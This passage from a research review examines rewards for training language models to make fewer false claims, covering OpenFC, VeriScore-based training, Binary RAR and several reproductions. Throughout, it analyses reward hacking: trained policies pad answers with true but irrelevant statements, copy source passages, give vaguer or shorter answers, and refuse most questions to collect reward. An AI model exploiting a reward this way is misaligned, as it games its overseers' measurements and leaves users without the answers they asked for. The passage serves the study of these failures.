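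OpenFC first learned from 4,361 worked examples. A larger search model proposed each step, GPT-5.1 corrected poor steps before they ran, and the researchers kept only examples that ended in the right verdict. OpenFC then trained with GRPO on 7,483 claims, mostly harder ones. A correct verdict earned 1 point, proper formatting 0.05, and efficient searching up to 0.15. Only attempts with more than three tool calls could earn the efficiency bonus, which halved for every two calls beyond the shortest successful attempt on the same claim. Unlike OpenReward's bonus, which encourages searching, this one mainly discourages unnecessary searching.

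OpenFC averaged 70.4% accuracy across six collections of claims. The same Qwen model with the same tools but no special training scored 50.6%, and GPT-5.4 with its own search tools scored 65.0%. This is the clearest evidence that training can make a small model much better at checking claims.

OpenFC's lead over GPT-5.4 came almost entirely from the three collections that also supplied training claims, though. It averaged 84.1% on those, against 73.8% for GPT-5.4. On the other three they were almost level, at 56.7% and 56.1%. A policy in training will produce claims about whatever its prompts cover, so the results on the other three are probably the better guide to how OpenFC would do as a judge.

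Some of OpenFC's errors would also hurt a reward. In HealthFC, a set of health claims with verdicts from medical experts, only 36% of the claims that OpenFC called refuted had been labelled refuted by the experts. The experts had marked most of the claims as lacking enough evidence, and OpenFC recognised only 40% of those cases. A contradiction-based reward that relied on OpenFC's verdicts would often punish the policy for claims that nobody had shown to be false.

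OpenFC makes about nine tool calls per claim, while VeriScore makes one search. A training run that needs half a million searches with VeriScore would therefore need nearly five million tool calls with OpenFC. Wang and colleagues tested OpenFC only on fixed claims and did not use it to train another model.

### From better verdicts to better models

Findeis and colleagues didn't train a policy on their judge's verdicts either. The other three systems supplied a training signal, but only Themis scored new responses during reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the models trained with Themis to ones trained with ordinary reward models in 32% of comparisons, averaged over four tasks. That number is hard to interpret without the shares of ties and losses.

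Peng et al. and Hu et al. each used DPO to train models on pairs that their judges had chosen. The table compares these models with models trained on pairs chosen by an ordinary judge, as tested on TriviaQA (trivia questions with short answers) and TruthfulQA.

| Judge tested | Model trained | Test | Before training | Ordinary judge's pairs | Tested judge's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAgent | Zephyr 7B | TriviaQA | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
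| RewardAgent | Zephyr 7B | TruthfulQA | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| OpenReward | Qwen 3B | TriviaQA | 42.3 | 43.7 | 44.6 |
| OpenReward | Qwen 3B | TruthfulQA | 32.2 | 32.1 | 34.0 |
| OpenReward | Qwen 7B | TriviaQA | 50.2 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| OpenReward | Qwen 7B | TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

The tested judges did better in five of the six comparisons, usually by a few points. But RewardAgent appears to have run in its default mode, which takes evidence from memory, so its results don't show whether search helps. OpenReward beat RM-R1 by 37 points on OpenReward's own test pairs, but the models trained with it led by only about one point in average score, which also included a third benchmark. OpenReward produced no gain for the larger Qwen model on TriviaQA, the test that depends most directly on knowing facts.

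Because DPO uses answers written in advance, these results can't show whether a policy would learn to exploit what the judge misses. Both sets of benchmarks are also mostly short questions and instruction-following tasks. A search-grounded judge is meant to reduce false claims in long answers, but neither experiment counted such claims in the trained models' long answers.

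## What does a model learn when supported claims earn reward?

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen et al., released in 2025 and presented at ICML 2026) gives the most detailed answer. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore as the judge during online training, then counted the supported and unsupported claims in the trained model's long answers. The model made far fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones. Another group has since tried to reproduce the gain with a much smaller training budget and found almost no improvement.

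### Training against a live search judge

The project started from a weakness in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. On six sets of factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% factual precision, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the long reasoning. QwQ-32B scored 13 points below its counterpart. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may be different today. Chen and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained to reason about math and code but not facts, and they set out to train a chain of thought that would improve factual precision.

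The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and about 7,000 synthetic prompts. They had first tried using a language model to pick factual questions out of real chat logs, but it was unreliable. So they had Llama 4 write new questions, with real user prompts and existing factual questions as examples. The published samples mostly ask for explanations, such as how anti-reflective coatings work or how credit card interest is calculated.

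For supervised training, the starting model wrote ten responses to each of the first 3,000 prompts, and the response with the highest precision became the training target. The model was first given two worked examples that demonstrate caution. In one, the reasoning leaves open whether two or six people died at a protest before the Haymarket riot of 1886, and the final answer gives the number only as "several".

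Chen and colleagues used the remaining 4,000 prompts for GRPO. In the main run, the reward included the precision term and the 0.1 preference bonus but not the detail term. For comparison, they also trained a model with DPO on 3,700 pairs of responses. They chose pairs with the largest gap in precision whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. Without this limit, DPO tends to teach the model to prefer shorter answers, because removing false claims also shortens an answer.

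| Model | Precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised training only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GPT-4o judged each answer against the starting model's answer to the same prompt, so a 50% win rate means neither model was better overall.

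Supervised training alone produced nearly half of the 23-point gain in precision, but it reduced the number of supported claims by about a quarter. GRPO then added another 12 points and raised the number of supported claims above its original level. VeriScore also marks down true claims that it can't confirm, so some of the gain in precision could come from the model choosing claims that are easier to find online.

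DPO reached almost the same precision as GRPO but had a much lower win rate. The comparison isn't quite even, because DPO's pairs reflected only precision, while GRPO's reward also included the preference bonus. A GRPO run without the bonus had a win rate of 43.5%. So about 11 points of the 17-point gap in win rate between DPO and the main GRPO model came from the bonus, and 6 came from everything else that differed.

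The averages also hide large differences between the test sets:

| Test set | Precision, before and after | Supported claims, before and after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (questions about objects and concepts) | 60.0 → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA (information-seeking questions) | 48.3 → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact (factual user requests) | 60.2 → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
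| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard (difficult questions checked by people) | 22.2 → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard (chat prompts that often cause errors) | 53.3 → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

Precision rose by about 20 points or more on every dataset, but the number of supported claims hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA. (The starting model's six figures for supported claims average 24.1, not the published 23.5, which would make the overall increase 20% instead of 23%.) Factory-Hard had by far the largest gain on both measures and was the only dataset with a win rate below 50%. Dividing average supported claims by average precision suggests that the model made about 35 claims per response there before training and 37 afterwards, so it seems to have replaced about a dozen unsupported claims with supported ones.

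The policy saw only the reward, never the search results, so the new claims could hardly be facts about obscure subjects that it learned in training. Training could only make it choose differently among things it could already write. A printed example about Bellevue Hospital in New York illustrates this. The starting model invented a founder and a number of emergency visits, and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as a staff psychiatrist. After training, the model left out the founder and the visit count and added the street address.

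The new answer is a real improvement, but it also includes a section on accessibility explaining that a hospital in Manhattan is easy to reach. The model's reasoning includes a claim that it has verified the address before, but it had no search tool and could only have recalled the address. In an analysis by a larger Llama model, the trained model's reasoning contained a lot of summarizing, defining and comparing, unlike reasoning about math, which typically involves checking and backtracking.

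### True statements that don't answer the question

Chen and colleagues trained more versions with different combinations of the three reward terms. In the table, $\lambda$ is the weight on detail and $\mu$ is the weight on the preference bonus, which they call the relevance term.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
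| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, the model made less than half as many unsupported claims. Its answers didn't become terse, although Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision usually has that effect. The extra 1 in the denominator, which favors longer accurate answers, probably helped. But GPT-4o rated the untrained model's answers as better more than half the time, which suggests that some of the supported claims weren't very useful to the person asking.

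Adding the detail term made this worse but improved both factual measures, raising precision by almost five points and supported claims by eight. The gain in precision is surprising, because a reward for more claims would be expected to lead the model to make riskier ones. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

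Their example about the attorney Leon Wildes is an extreme case of this. A model that knows little about Wildes takes a risk with every claim about his life, while nearly all its claims about immigration law will be supported. Suppose five of its ten claims about him are supported. The precision term is then 5/11, or 0.45. If the model adds ten correct statements about immigration law, the precision term rises to 15/21, or 0.71, and the detail term rises too, although the reader learns nothing more about Wildes.

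The detail term is too small to explain much of this. With $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30 supported claims to 38 adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision adds around 0.05. The term may still have pushed the model further towards general statements, but the paper gives one result per setting, so some of the difference between the two runs could be chance.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a simpler setting in which the problem is easier to see. Their policy receives passages along with each question, and a checker decides whether those passages support each sentence of the answer. No judge searches for anything. The reward is the share of supported sentences, and the safest sentence is one copied from the passages. They write the reward as

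$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, $s_c$ the rate at which copied sentences pass, and $s_a$ the rate for sentences the model wrote itself. Since $s_c$ is higher, the reward rises with copying even if the model's own sentences get no better. The same arithmetic works for general statements. If 45% of specific claims find support and 95% of general ones do, an answer that consists half of general claims scores 70%.

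When Pham and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward with GRPO, the share of supported sentences rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. But the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, the copied share rose from 39% to 73%, and a score for containing the reference answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Adding a KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the model's refusal rate more than doubled and it wrote more sentences that needed no evidence, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. With a penalty on copying instead, the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions.

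GRPO contributes to the problem because it gives every word of a response the same advantage, so an irrelevant sentence in an otherwise accurate answer becomes more likely along with the good ones. Pham and colleagues instead score each sentence separately, giving credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the passages support it, and it goes beyond what the question already says. Across their tests, the median drop in errors in the model's own sentences was 38%, and the median increase in supported sentences of its own was 46%. A search-grounded judge could also score each sentence, but it would need a different test for relevance, because an irrelevant sentence about immigration law can still be the model's own and add information beyond the question.

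### How strong does a relevance term have to be?

Chen and colleagues' relevance term scores the whole answer. Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding this term lowered precision by 1.6 points and supported claims by one per response, but raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The judge during training was the 8-billion-parameter starting model, instructed not to check facts or factor in length. The improvement held when GPT-4o, a much stronger model, was the judge, so the policy hadn't merely learned to score well with the smaller one.

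The problem came back when Chen and colleagues raised the weight on detail to 0.1. The model then gave 88% more supported claims than before training, but unsupported claims also rose, to 17 per response, and its win rate dropped to 45.7%. With a weight of 0.01, the win rate stayed just above 50%, and they consider that version reasonable for someone who wants more detail.

The bonus can't exceed 0.1, so how well it works should depend on how much the model knows about the subject. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, adding ten true but irrelevant ones would raise the precision term from 0.73 to 0.78, which isn't enough to make up for losing the bonus. On an obscure subject where only 10 of 40 claims are supported, the precision term is 0.24. A dozen safe statements about something else would earn 0.92, so the policy should give up the bonus. The large gain and low win rate on Factory-Hard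 would fit this explanation, but other differences between the test sets could also explain them.

Adding a reward term for detail doesn't always make answers less useful. Li and colleagues, who built the checklist reward, also used FActScore as a reward to train comparison models, starting from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With FActScore as the only factual reward, precision on questions drawn from Wikipedia rose from 53.2% to 64.7%, but recall (the number of supported claims relative to a fixed target) fell slightly. Win rates on LongFact and Factory were about 30%. When they added a term for the number of claims, the win rates rose to 70.3% and 61.5%, but precision on the Wikipedia questions fell to 56.8%.

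This is the opposite of what the detail term did to the win rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues' starting model left out a lot. Its recall on LongFact was 0.40, against 0.61 for the Qwen model it was made from, so it could add relevant facts before it needed padding. A judge that gives longer answers higher scores would also have helped.

In the checklist experiments, the balance of rewards strongly affected what the model said. Training on the truthfulness score alone raised precision on the Wikipedia questions from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. When the checklist supplied half of the factual reward, precision reached only 55.2%, but recall rose slightly, to 0.68.

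### A reproduction on a small budget

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained models with five methods, including Chen and colleagues', and couldn't fully reproduce the published results of any. Two of the others, FLAME and FactAlign, also rank long answers by the share or number of supported claims. FLAME uses DPO, and FactAlign uses a related method that labels single responses as good or bad. The remaining two, KnowRL and FAITH, were built mainly around short questions with known answers.

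The failures took several forms. FLAME's accuracy gain was about half its published size, and its answers had a win rate of 37.7% over standard training, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. FactAlign's released model was better than its starting model, but a version that Amatya and colleagues retrained was worse. KnowRL's released model raised its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that score excludes refusals. The model refused 93% of the 500 questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

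KnowRL's reward encourages refusal. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $3p - 1$ on average if it attempts an answer. Declining earns more on average whenever $p$ is below two thirds. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, a model that is equally unsure can earn points by changing the subject.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Chen and colleagues had used, with each of the five methods. They scored the long answers with VeriScore and then rescored them without credit for claims that a language model labelled irrelevant to the prompt.

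| Training method | Biographies: precision | Biographies: relevant claims only | Alpaca-Fact: precision | Alpaca-Fact: relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
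| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH's high precision on biographies comes from answers of about three words, which average less than one supported claim each. Chen and colleagues' method produced one small, statistically significant gain. With the relevance filter applied, it raised VeriScore's combined measure of precision and detail on biographies by 0.017 over the untrained model. The gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed the number of claims that counts as full detail from 20 to 23.

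The filter lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. With Chen and colleagues' reward, 36% of the biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim. This isn't strong evidence of gaming, because the share ranged from 36% to 46% across the methods with long answers. The untrained model also lost 7 points on biographies and 13 on Alpaca-Fact, so Llama evidently pads its answers even without a reward that encourages it.

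Some biographies scored high on precision without describing the person asked about. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it might not have any information on him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and got 0.84. Both answers came from a first run, in which Amatya and colleagues left the relevance term out of the reward. In a second run with the full reward, responses with more irrelevant claims still tended to score higher, and the relevance term made no measurable difference to the results.

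### Does the failed reproduction count against the original result?

The model did not improve by much, because Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. They also trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole network. The average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80, so the policy had barely begun to learn what the reward favored. Amatya and colleagues had predicted before the evaluation that any gain would be far below the published one, and they present the run as a test of a tenth of the training budget, not of the method.

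One discrepancy is harder to explain by the short GRPO run. In the original experiment, supervised training alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on AlpacaFact. When Amatya and colleagues trained on the same 3,000 released examples, precision stayed where it was on both. The two groups' models had almost the same precision on biographies after this stage, 36.5% and 35.3%, but the untrained model had scored nine points higher in the reproduction.

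The two groups used different samples of biographies and may have generated the answers differently, so no one can say which baseline is better. But part of the published gain on biographies may depend on how the untrained model generated its answers. Amatya and colleagues also found that precision changed more with the evidence source than with the training method.

They found a side effect that Chen and colleagues hadn't tested for. The untrained model declined 81% of the questions in SimpleQA, but after training on Chen and colleagues' data it declined only 41%. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2% of all questions, while wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53%. On TruthfulQA, correct answers fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. So a model can become less careful with single-fact questions even as it becomes more careful in long explanations. Nearly all of the change in these scores came from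 supervised training, before the judge scored any new responses, and a longer GRPO run might have corrected it or made it worse.

Neither group had people check the claims of a fully trained model. Chen and colleagues did no human validation because of the cost, and they acknowledge that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They ran VeriScore with different language models in training and evaluation, which guards against the quirks of one language model but not against irrelevant claims, since both versions give credit for them.

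Two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. When they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore therefore seems more likely to understate precision than to inflate it, at least for models with little training against it. The annotators agreed with only 55% of the relevance filter's decisions to remove a claim as irrelevant, so the loss of 4 to 15 points is an upper limit, and the real figure may be closer to half that.

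The padding that Amatya and colleagues measured was too small to explain a gain of 23 points. On Alpaca-Fact, the filter lowered the score of the model trained with Chen and colleagues' method by only about 3 points more than it lowered the untrained model's, and on biographies it lowered the trained model's score by less. But Amatya and colleagues had barely trained their model, and a policy trained for ten times as many steps would have had more opportunity to learn to pad. Chen and colleagues' win rate is some evidence that their model mostly stayed on topic, but GPT-4o compared overall quality and didn't check each claim. The outside evidence for a real gain in accuracy comes mainly from Tian and colleagues' older experiment with DPO, in which human raters checked the facts.

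## Does an all-or-nothing check for contradictions work better?

When a reward counts supported claims, a policy can make up for a false statement by adding safe ones. Binary RAR prevents this by giving no reward to a response that contains any contradiction. Tong Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce false claims without making a model less useful, and in their experiments Binary RAR did better than a VeriScore reward at both. Another group later compared the two rewards and found almost no difference.

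### A reward from saved pages

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to select prompts that call for checkable facts. For each one, they queried Google with the response recorded in WildChat and saved up to ten relevant pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages.

During training, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. For each response, BM25, a standard method of ranking text by shared words, picks eight 512-token passages from the saved pages. Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, then reads the prompt, the response and the passages and looks for contradictions, such as a wrong date, name or cause. The researchers instruct it to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences, and not to count omissions as errors.

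The eight passages total about 4,100 tokens, however long the response is. A biography with 30 claims therefore gets no more evidence than a two-sentence answer, so the check is least thorough for the responses with the most claims that could be wrong.

### Fewer false claims, and answers people might still want

The main experiments started from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of unsupported claims in long answers, averaged over biographies and WildHallucination, a set of prompts about people, places and technical subjects, many of them rare. It also shows the share of short questions that the model answered wrongly. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers to general requests, and a higher score is better. The last column averages ten tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval.

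| Training | Long answers: unsupported claims | Short questions: wrong answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised, on responses with high VeriScores | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO, on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Online, judge without retrieval | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
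| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore is small and comes almost entirely from biographies, where 45.8% of claims lacked support with Binary RAR and 51.7% with VeriScore. On WildHallucination, the rates were nearly the same, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The difference was larger for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, whose average rate of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with Binary RAR and to 46.9% with VeriScore.

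The bigger difference is in usefulness. On AlpacaEval, a chat test, the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points, while the Binary RAR model lost less than one. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another chat test, account for about four fifths of the VeriScore model's total loss across the ten tests. Math and coding scores hardly changed with either reward.

Binary RAR training typically ran for 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 because further training made the model worse at general tasks. With more steps, VeriScore might have matched binary RAR at reducing false claims, but with a larger loss of usefulness. But the evaluation of long answers probably favored VeriScore, because it extracted and labeled claims using the same instructions as the VeriScore reward.

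The VeriScore reward in this comparison was also just the share of claims that were supported. It left out the preference bonus that Xilun Chen and colleagues had used to keep answers useful, so Binary RAR might have had a smaller advantage over their full reward.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Much of the improvement on short questions came from a change in which questions the model answers. The tests were PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. After Binary RAR training, the model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. When it answered, it was right 40.2% of the time on PopQA, up from 22.3%, and 60.9% of the time on GPQA, up from 49.4%.

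The model's caution reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%, so the model lost roughly one right answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and right ones from about 49% to 44%, or one right answer lost for every five wrong ones avoided. The model lost more right answers per wrong one avoided on GPQA probably because even a guess on a multiple-choice question is sometimes right.

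Training barely changed how many questions the model could answer correctly. When the researchers required it to answer every question, its accuracy rose from 20.2% before training to 20.6% after on PopQA, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. In the conference version of the paper, published at ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues report a 54.4% reduction in short-form hallucinations. This is the same drop from 60.6% to 27.6% that they found in 2025, and all of it comes from the model declining to answer.

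Under Binary RAR, declining to answer earns at least as much reward on average as attempting the question, however confident the model is. If the policy has probability $p$ of answering correctly and the judge catches every mistake, an attempt earns $p$ on average. Saying "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. A policy could therefore maximize this reward by refusing every question. KnowRL's reward favors declining only when the model is unsure.

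The KL penalty discourages this because Qwen3 rarely declines before training, so declining a question it would normally answer moves it away from its starting behavior. The model gains little reward by refusing when a correct answer is already likely, but a lot when most of its answers would be wrong. Chen and colleagues explain in much the same way why the model kept most of its correct answers.

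### Biographies with half the claims

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. That leaves a reader with about 5 unsupported claims to sort through instead of 21. These averages don't show whether the supported claims stayed the same or whether general ones replaced some of the specific ones.

This drop is surprisingly large given that the judge penalizes only contradictions. Contradictions were rare in Song and colleagues' hand-labeled sample, so most of the missing claims in these biographies had probably never reduced the policy's reward by themselves.

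One possible explanation is that a zero reward doesn't identify which claim caused it. GRPO makes the whole response less likely, including invented details that no passage contradicted. If the policy can't distinguish inventions the judge will catch from those it won't, it may learn to leave out both. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it would explain why a contradiction-based reward does so well on a support-based measurement.

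Answers to general requests also became shorter, but their AlpacaEval win rate, without any adjustment for length, barely changed: it was 59.4% before training and 59.3% after. GPT-4.1 judged those comparisons, and a human expert might think the shorter answers were missing something.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict helps

To find out which part of the design mattered, Chen and colleagues trained models with three other rewards. The simplest converted VeriScore into a pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5. This binary reward still produced less useful answers, which they attribute to VeriScore's sensitivity to writing style. A threshold of 0.5 is also far from all-or-nothing, because the policy can still offset false claims by adding a few safe statements to a response that would otherwise fall just below it.

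Another version rewarded the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict. This has an advantage when the search returns only irrelevant pages, because every response gets the same score and the policy learns nothing, whereas a support-based score could still vary by chance. But even without the demand for support, the policy learned to pad its responses with correct statements that were less relevant to the request, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

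In the last and most informative alternative, the same judge read the whole response but gave a score from 0 to 10 instead of an all-or-nothing verdict. The policy learned to write in styles that the judge scored higher.

GRPO can make this problem much worse. Suppose four responses contain no errors and the judge gives them 8, 9, 9 and 10, perhaps because one has neater formatting. The advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The nonzero ones are larger in magnitude than the ±1 a binary judge would produce if two of the four responses contained contradictions, so a preference for neat formatting can affect the policy as much as a factual error. With a binary verdict, all four responses get a reward of 1, and the judge's stylistic preferences have no effect.

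Chen and colleagues conclude that Binary RAR works because the judge evaluates the response as a whole and gives a binary verdict. The comparison with 0-to-10 ratings supports using a binary verdict. But they didn't test whole-response evaluation against a judge that extracts claims, checks each one separately and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction. Such a judge would be just as strict and might catch more errors because it could retrieve evidence for each claim.

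### Can a policy cheat by saying less?

Chen and colleagues' experiment with the KL penalty shows that a model can cheat by giving short, uninformative answers, although they write in a summary for general readers that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers." With the penalty's weight $\beta$ at 0.001, the policy learned to give very short responses that contained few false claims but little information, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this.

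A developer who uses Binary RAR needs a measure of usefulness to choose $\beta$, because the reward improves as the answers become less informative.

The conference version also includes a theoretical argument that the method makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. A standard result about this kind of training objective shows why. The policy that strikes the best possible balance between reward and KL penalty gives each response the probability

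$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $r$ is the same for every response that passes, training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If one error-free response was twice as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. A reward with many levels doesn't have this property, because it also changes the balance among correct responses.

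But this doesn't preserve average answer length. Suppose the starting model gives a detailed answer 90% of the time and a brief one 10% of the time, and that 20% of the detailed answers and 80% of the brief ones pass. Out of 100 responses, 18 detailed and 8 brief ones pass. If training removes every failing response, brief answers rise from 10% of the total to 31%, even though the proportions among the passing responses stay the same.

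The result also describes a policy at the exact optimum, which a real training run may not reach. "Error-free" can only mean that the judge found no contradiction, so a fabrication that the saved pages don't cover gets the same boost as a true statement.

The check also doesn't penalize vagueness. A judge can contradict the claim that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951, but it can't contradict "born in the 1950s", which is true. The reward doesn't favor the exact year, even if the policy knows it. In one example from the paper, the Binary RAR model gives detailed guidance and the VeriScore model gives a more general overview. This suggests that the KL penalty can preserve detail, though one pair of answers can't show how often it does.

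### When every response fails

All-or-nothing scoring can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support claims, describes how a binary reward fails when nearly all responses in a GRPO group get zero. It therefore gives partial credit for good reasoning and correct formatting.

A single passing response out of eight still provides a strong signal, with an advantage of about 2.6. A group provides no signal only when all eight responses fail or all eight pass. How often this happens depends heavily on length. Suppose a biography has 30 claims and the judge has an independent 5% chance of finding a contradiction in each. About 21% of responses will pass, and all eight will fail only 14% of the time. If the chance is 10%, just 4% of responses will pass, and 71% of groups will provide no signal.

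Binary RAR evidently provided enough signal to improve both Qwen models. It probably helped that the judge let unverifiable claims pass, because requiring support for every claim would give almost every long biography a score of zero. But a stricter judge, a weaker starting model or longer responses could each make the reward much less efficient. Chen and colleagues didn't use Binary RAR for DPO because of a similar problem. Responses with equal scores can't form a preference pair, and for many prompts nearly all the responses would have had the same score.

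### A less favorable comparison

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained five models with both rewards and tested them on five sets of prompts that call for long answers. Its VeriScore reward included the terms for detail and relevance. The table gives average factual precision and VeriScore's combined measure of precision and detail, with GPT-5 as the checker.

| Starting model | Combined: before | Combined: VeriScore | Combined: Binary RAR | Precision: before | Precision: VeriScore | Precision: Binary RAR |
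|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points on the combined measure. Both raised the Llama models' scores, but only because the models included more supported claims. Precision stayed flat for the larger Llama model and fell for the smaller one. With Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR raised precision by 2.4 points, while the score for detail fell from 79.4 to 76.2. One would expect a reward for avoiding contradictions to shift the scores this way, but the effect is small.

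The two studies conflict most clearly on biographies. Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision from about 24% to 54% in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6% in Luo and colleagues'.

Luo and colleagues' own method raised Qwen3-8B's precision on the same biographies to 45.6%, so the test itself doesn't seem to explain why the reinforcement learning runs didn't make the model's biographies more accurate. They used VeriScore's search-based verdicts to label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 rewrite the final answers to rely on the reliable steps, and trained the model on the result.

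Those runs may have been too short or had too strong a KL penalty. Luo and colleagues give the formulas for both rewards but not the number of steps or the value of $\beta$. They were also presenting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune Binary RAR carefully than its inventors did. That doesn't make the inventors' result more reliable, because they had reason to favor Binary RAR. The 39% reduction in long-form hallucinations is best read as what Binary RAR can do in a well-tuned run, and a new run may not match it.

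The comparison also doesn't test Binary RAR's main selling point, that it keeps answers useful. The combined measure gives credit even for irrelevant claims, which Amatya and colleagues tried to filter out. If VeriScore training made answers less useful and Binary RAR training didn't, these scores might not show it.

### Evidence for somebody else's answer

The researchers found the saved pages by searching for statements in ChatGPT's recorded response, but the judge uses them to check what the policy, a different model, writes. This affects what Binary RAR can teach. If ChatGPT's biography of Ma covered his birth, teachers and recordings, the pages will probably help the judge check those subjects. But if the policy invents a prize, the pages may have nothing on prizes, in which case the judge would let the false claim pass.

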